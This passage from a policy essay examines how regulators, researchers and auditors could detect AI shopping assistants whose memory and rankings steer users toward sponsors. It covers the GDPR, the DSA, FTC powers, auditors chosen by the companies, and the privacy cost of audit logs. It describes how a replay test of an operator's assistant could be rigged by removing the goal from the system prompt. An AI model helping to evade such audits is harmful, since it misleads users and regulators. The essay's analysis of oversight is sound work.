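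Software can partly separate advertising from memory. In Wu and Bao's design, the assistant fetches ads through a separate request that respects the user's opt-out, and OpenAI says it already keeps its ad and chat systems apart. Under either arrangement, a team that works on memory could still judge its own software by revenue. Investment banks have had to separate their staff as well. After American regulators found that banks had published flattering research about their clients, a 2003 settlement barred the banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking business. An operator could likewise stop rewarding its memory engineers for sales, though this wouldn't help much at a retailer, where everyone's job is to sell.

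A legal duty of loyalty would forbid the operator from putting its own income ahead of the user's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* would place this duty on developers, so it wouldn't cover a shop that writes the system prompt for another company's model. American law professors, among them Jack Balkin, had earlier proposed similar duties for companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company that depends on advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because users can't complain about steering they can't detect. It would be more effective if the law also required operators to keep the four records and treated any missing records as evidence against the operator.

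### Who can obtain the records today

Users in Europe can request their own data under the GDPR. Dash and colleagues could trace ChatGPT's memory entries because each update left a message in the exported conversation, linked to the message before it. OpenAI's newer memory draws on many chats at once, so it may not leave such a trail. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) lists what 300 users received: account details, conversations, shared conversations, ratings of replies and files. The list includes no ranking scores, system prompts or payments. A data request can therefore help to detect reframing, but it is of little use for detecting selective recall.

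This route may become harder to use. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that would let companies refuse, delay or charge for a request on several grounds. One is that the request is not exclusively about data protection, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). Companies could use that ground against people who request their data to donate it to researchers. An opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard recommends that refusals depend on abusive intent. EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the changes were still before the Council and Parliament in July.

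The DSA gives researchers much wider access. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the act on 31 August 2026 and must meet extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers can then request non-public data to study systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists harm to consumer protection among those risks.

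The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers can request, for example, data used to personalise recommendations, data on ad targeting and prices, and the results of tests on new features. That covers much of what a replay test needs. Commercial reasons don't automatically entitle a company to refuse, but it can ask for stricter security. It can also object that the data doesn't exist, which gives an operator a reason not to log its ranking scores.

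It is less clear whether this access covers all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI qualified because of its 159.1 million search users in the EU, and that many chats never search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the headphone buyer's question triggers a web search, the request for data is fairly well supported. If the model answers only from the profile and its training, OpenAI could dispute the request. These rules don't cover a shop's assistant with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

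The process is also slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), researchers describe how the Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reject their request for TikTok data, which failed on five of seven criteria. One problem was that they had not sufficiently justified the data they wanted, which is difficult for outsiders because they have to describe records they have never seen. Vermeulen and Lemoine reported that by September the research group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. Someone who applied for ChatGPT data in January 2027 could expect a decision in late April or May, before any objections from OpenAI.

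Regulators don't have to wait for researchers, because the DSA lets them require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to the text published in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. These powers could help it find a goal that a developer has trained into a model, but they are poorly suited to examining a shop's ranking system or its contract with a headphone maker. The Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, which do not include those that give ordinary shopping advice.

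In the United States, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, either when it suspects a violation or for a general study such as the one on surveillance pricing. Internal documents were central to the FTC's case against Amazon. A settlement can impose duties that last for years, and could in principle require an operator to keep the four records and repeat the replay test annually. No such order about an assistant's memory appears to exist. Users and independent researchers can't use these powers, so they depend on what the FTC chooses to investigate.

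### Auditors chosen by the company

The DSA requires annual independent audits, but Olaizola Rosenblat notes that the companies select the auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2012 an FTC order required Facebook to get outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between 2015 and 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that data on its users had reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

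Whoever runs a replay test could be lenient simply by removing the goal from the system prompt and never checking the ranker. A regulator could prevent this by specifying all the runs beforehand and drawing the sample of conversations itself. Vetted researchers could then repeat some of the runs.

### The privacy cost

An audit log would contain some of the most private things people write. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified 21.3% as containing personal health data and 3.6% as posing a high or extreme privacy risk. An audit sample limited to shopping conversations would probably contain fewer of both.

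They also found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. An auditor could detect this only by reading the original remark, so the log would have to include it.

The operator could reduce the risk by keeping full records for only a small random sample. If its assistant makes a million product recommendations a day, the operator could keep every audit record for one day, let a regulator draw 1,000 at random, and then delete the rest. The auditor could run the replay on the company's own secure computers and take away only the counts. Users who later delete a chat should be able to remove it from the sample too.

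A sample that small would probably miss brief or narrow steering. If 1% of recommendations are for headphones and a sponsor's deal lasts six hours, the day's sample will contain only two or three relevant conversations. To catch such a deal, the operator would have to keep conversations from many more people.
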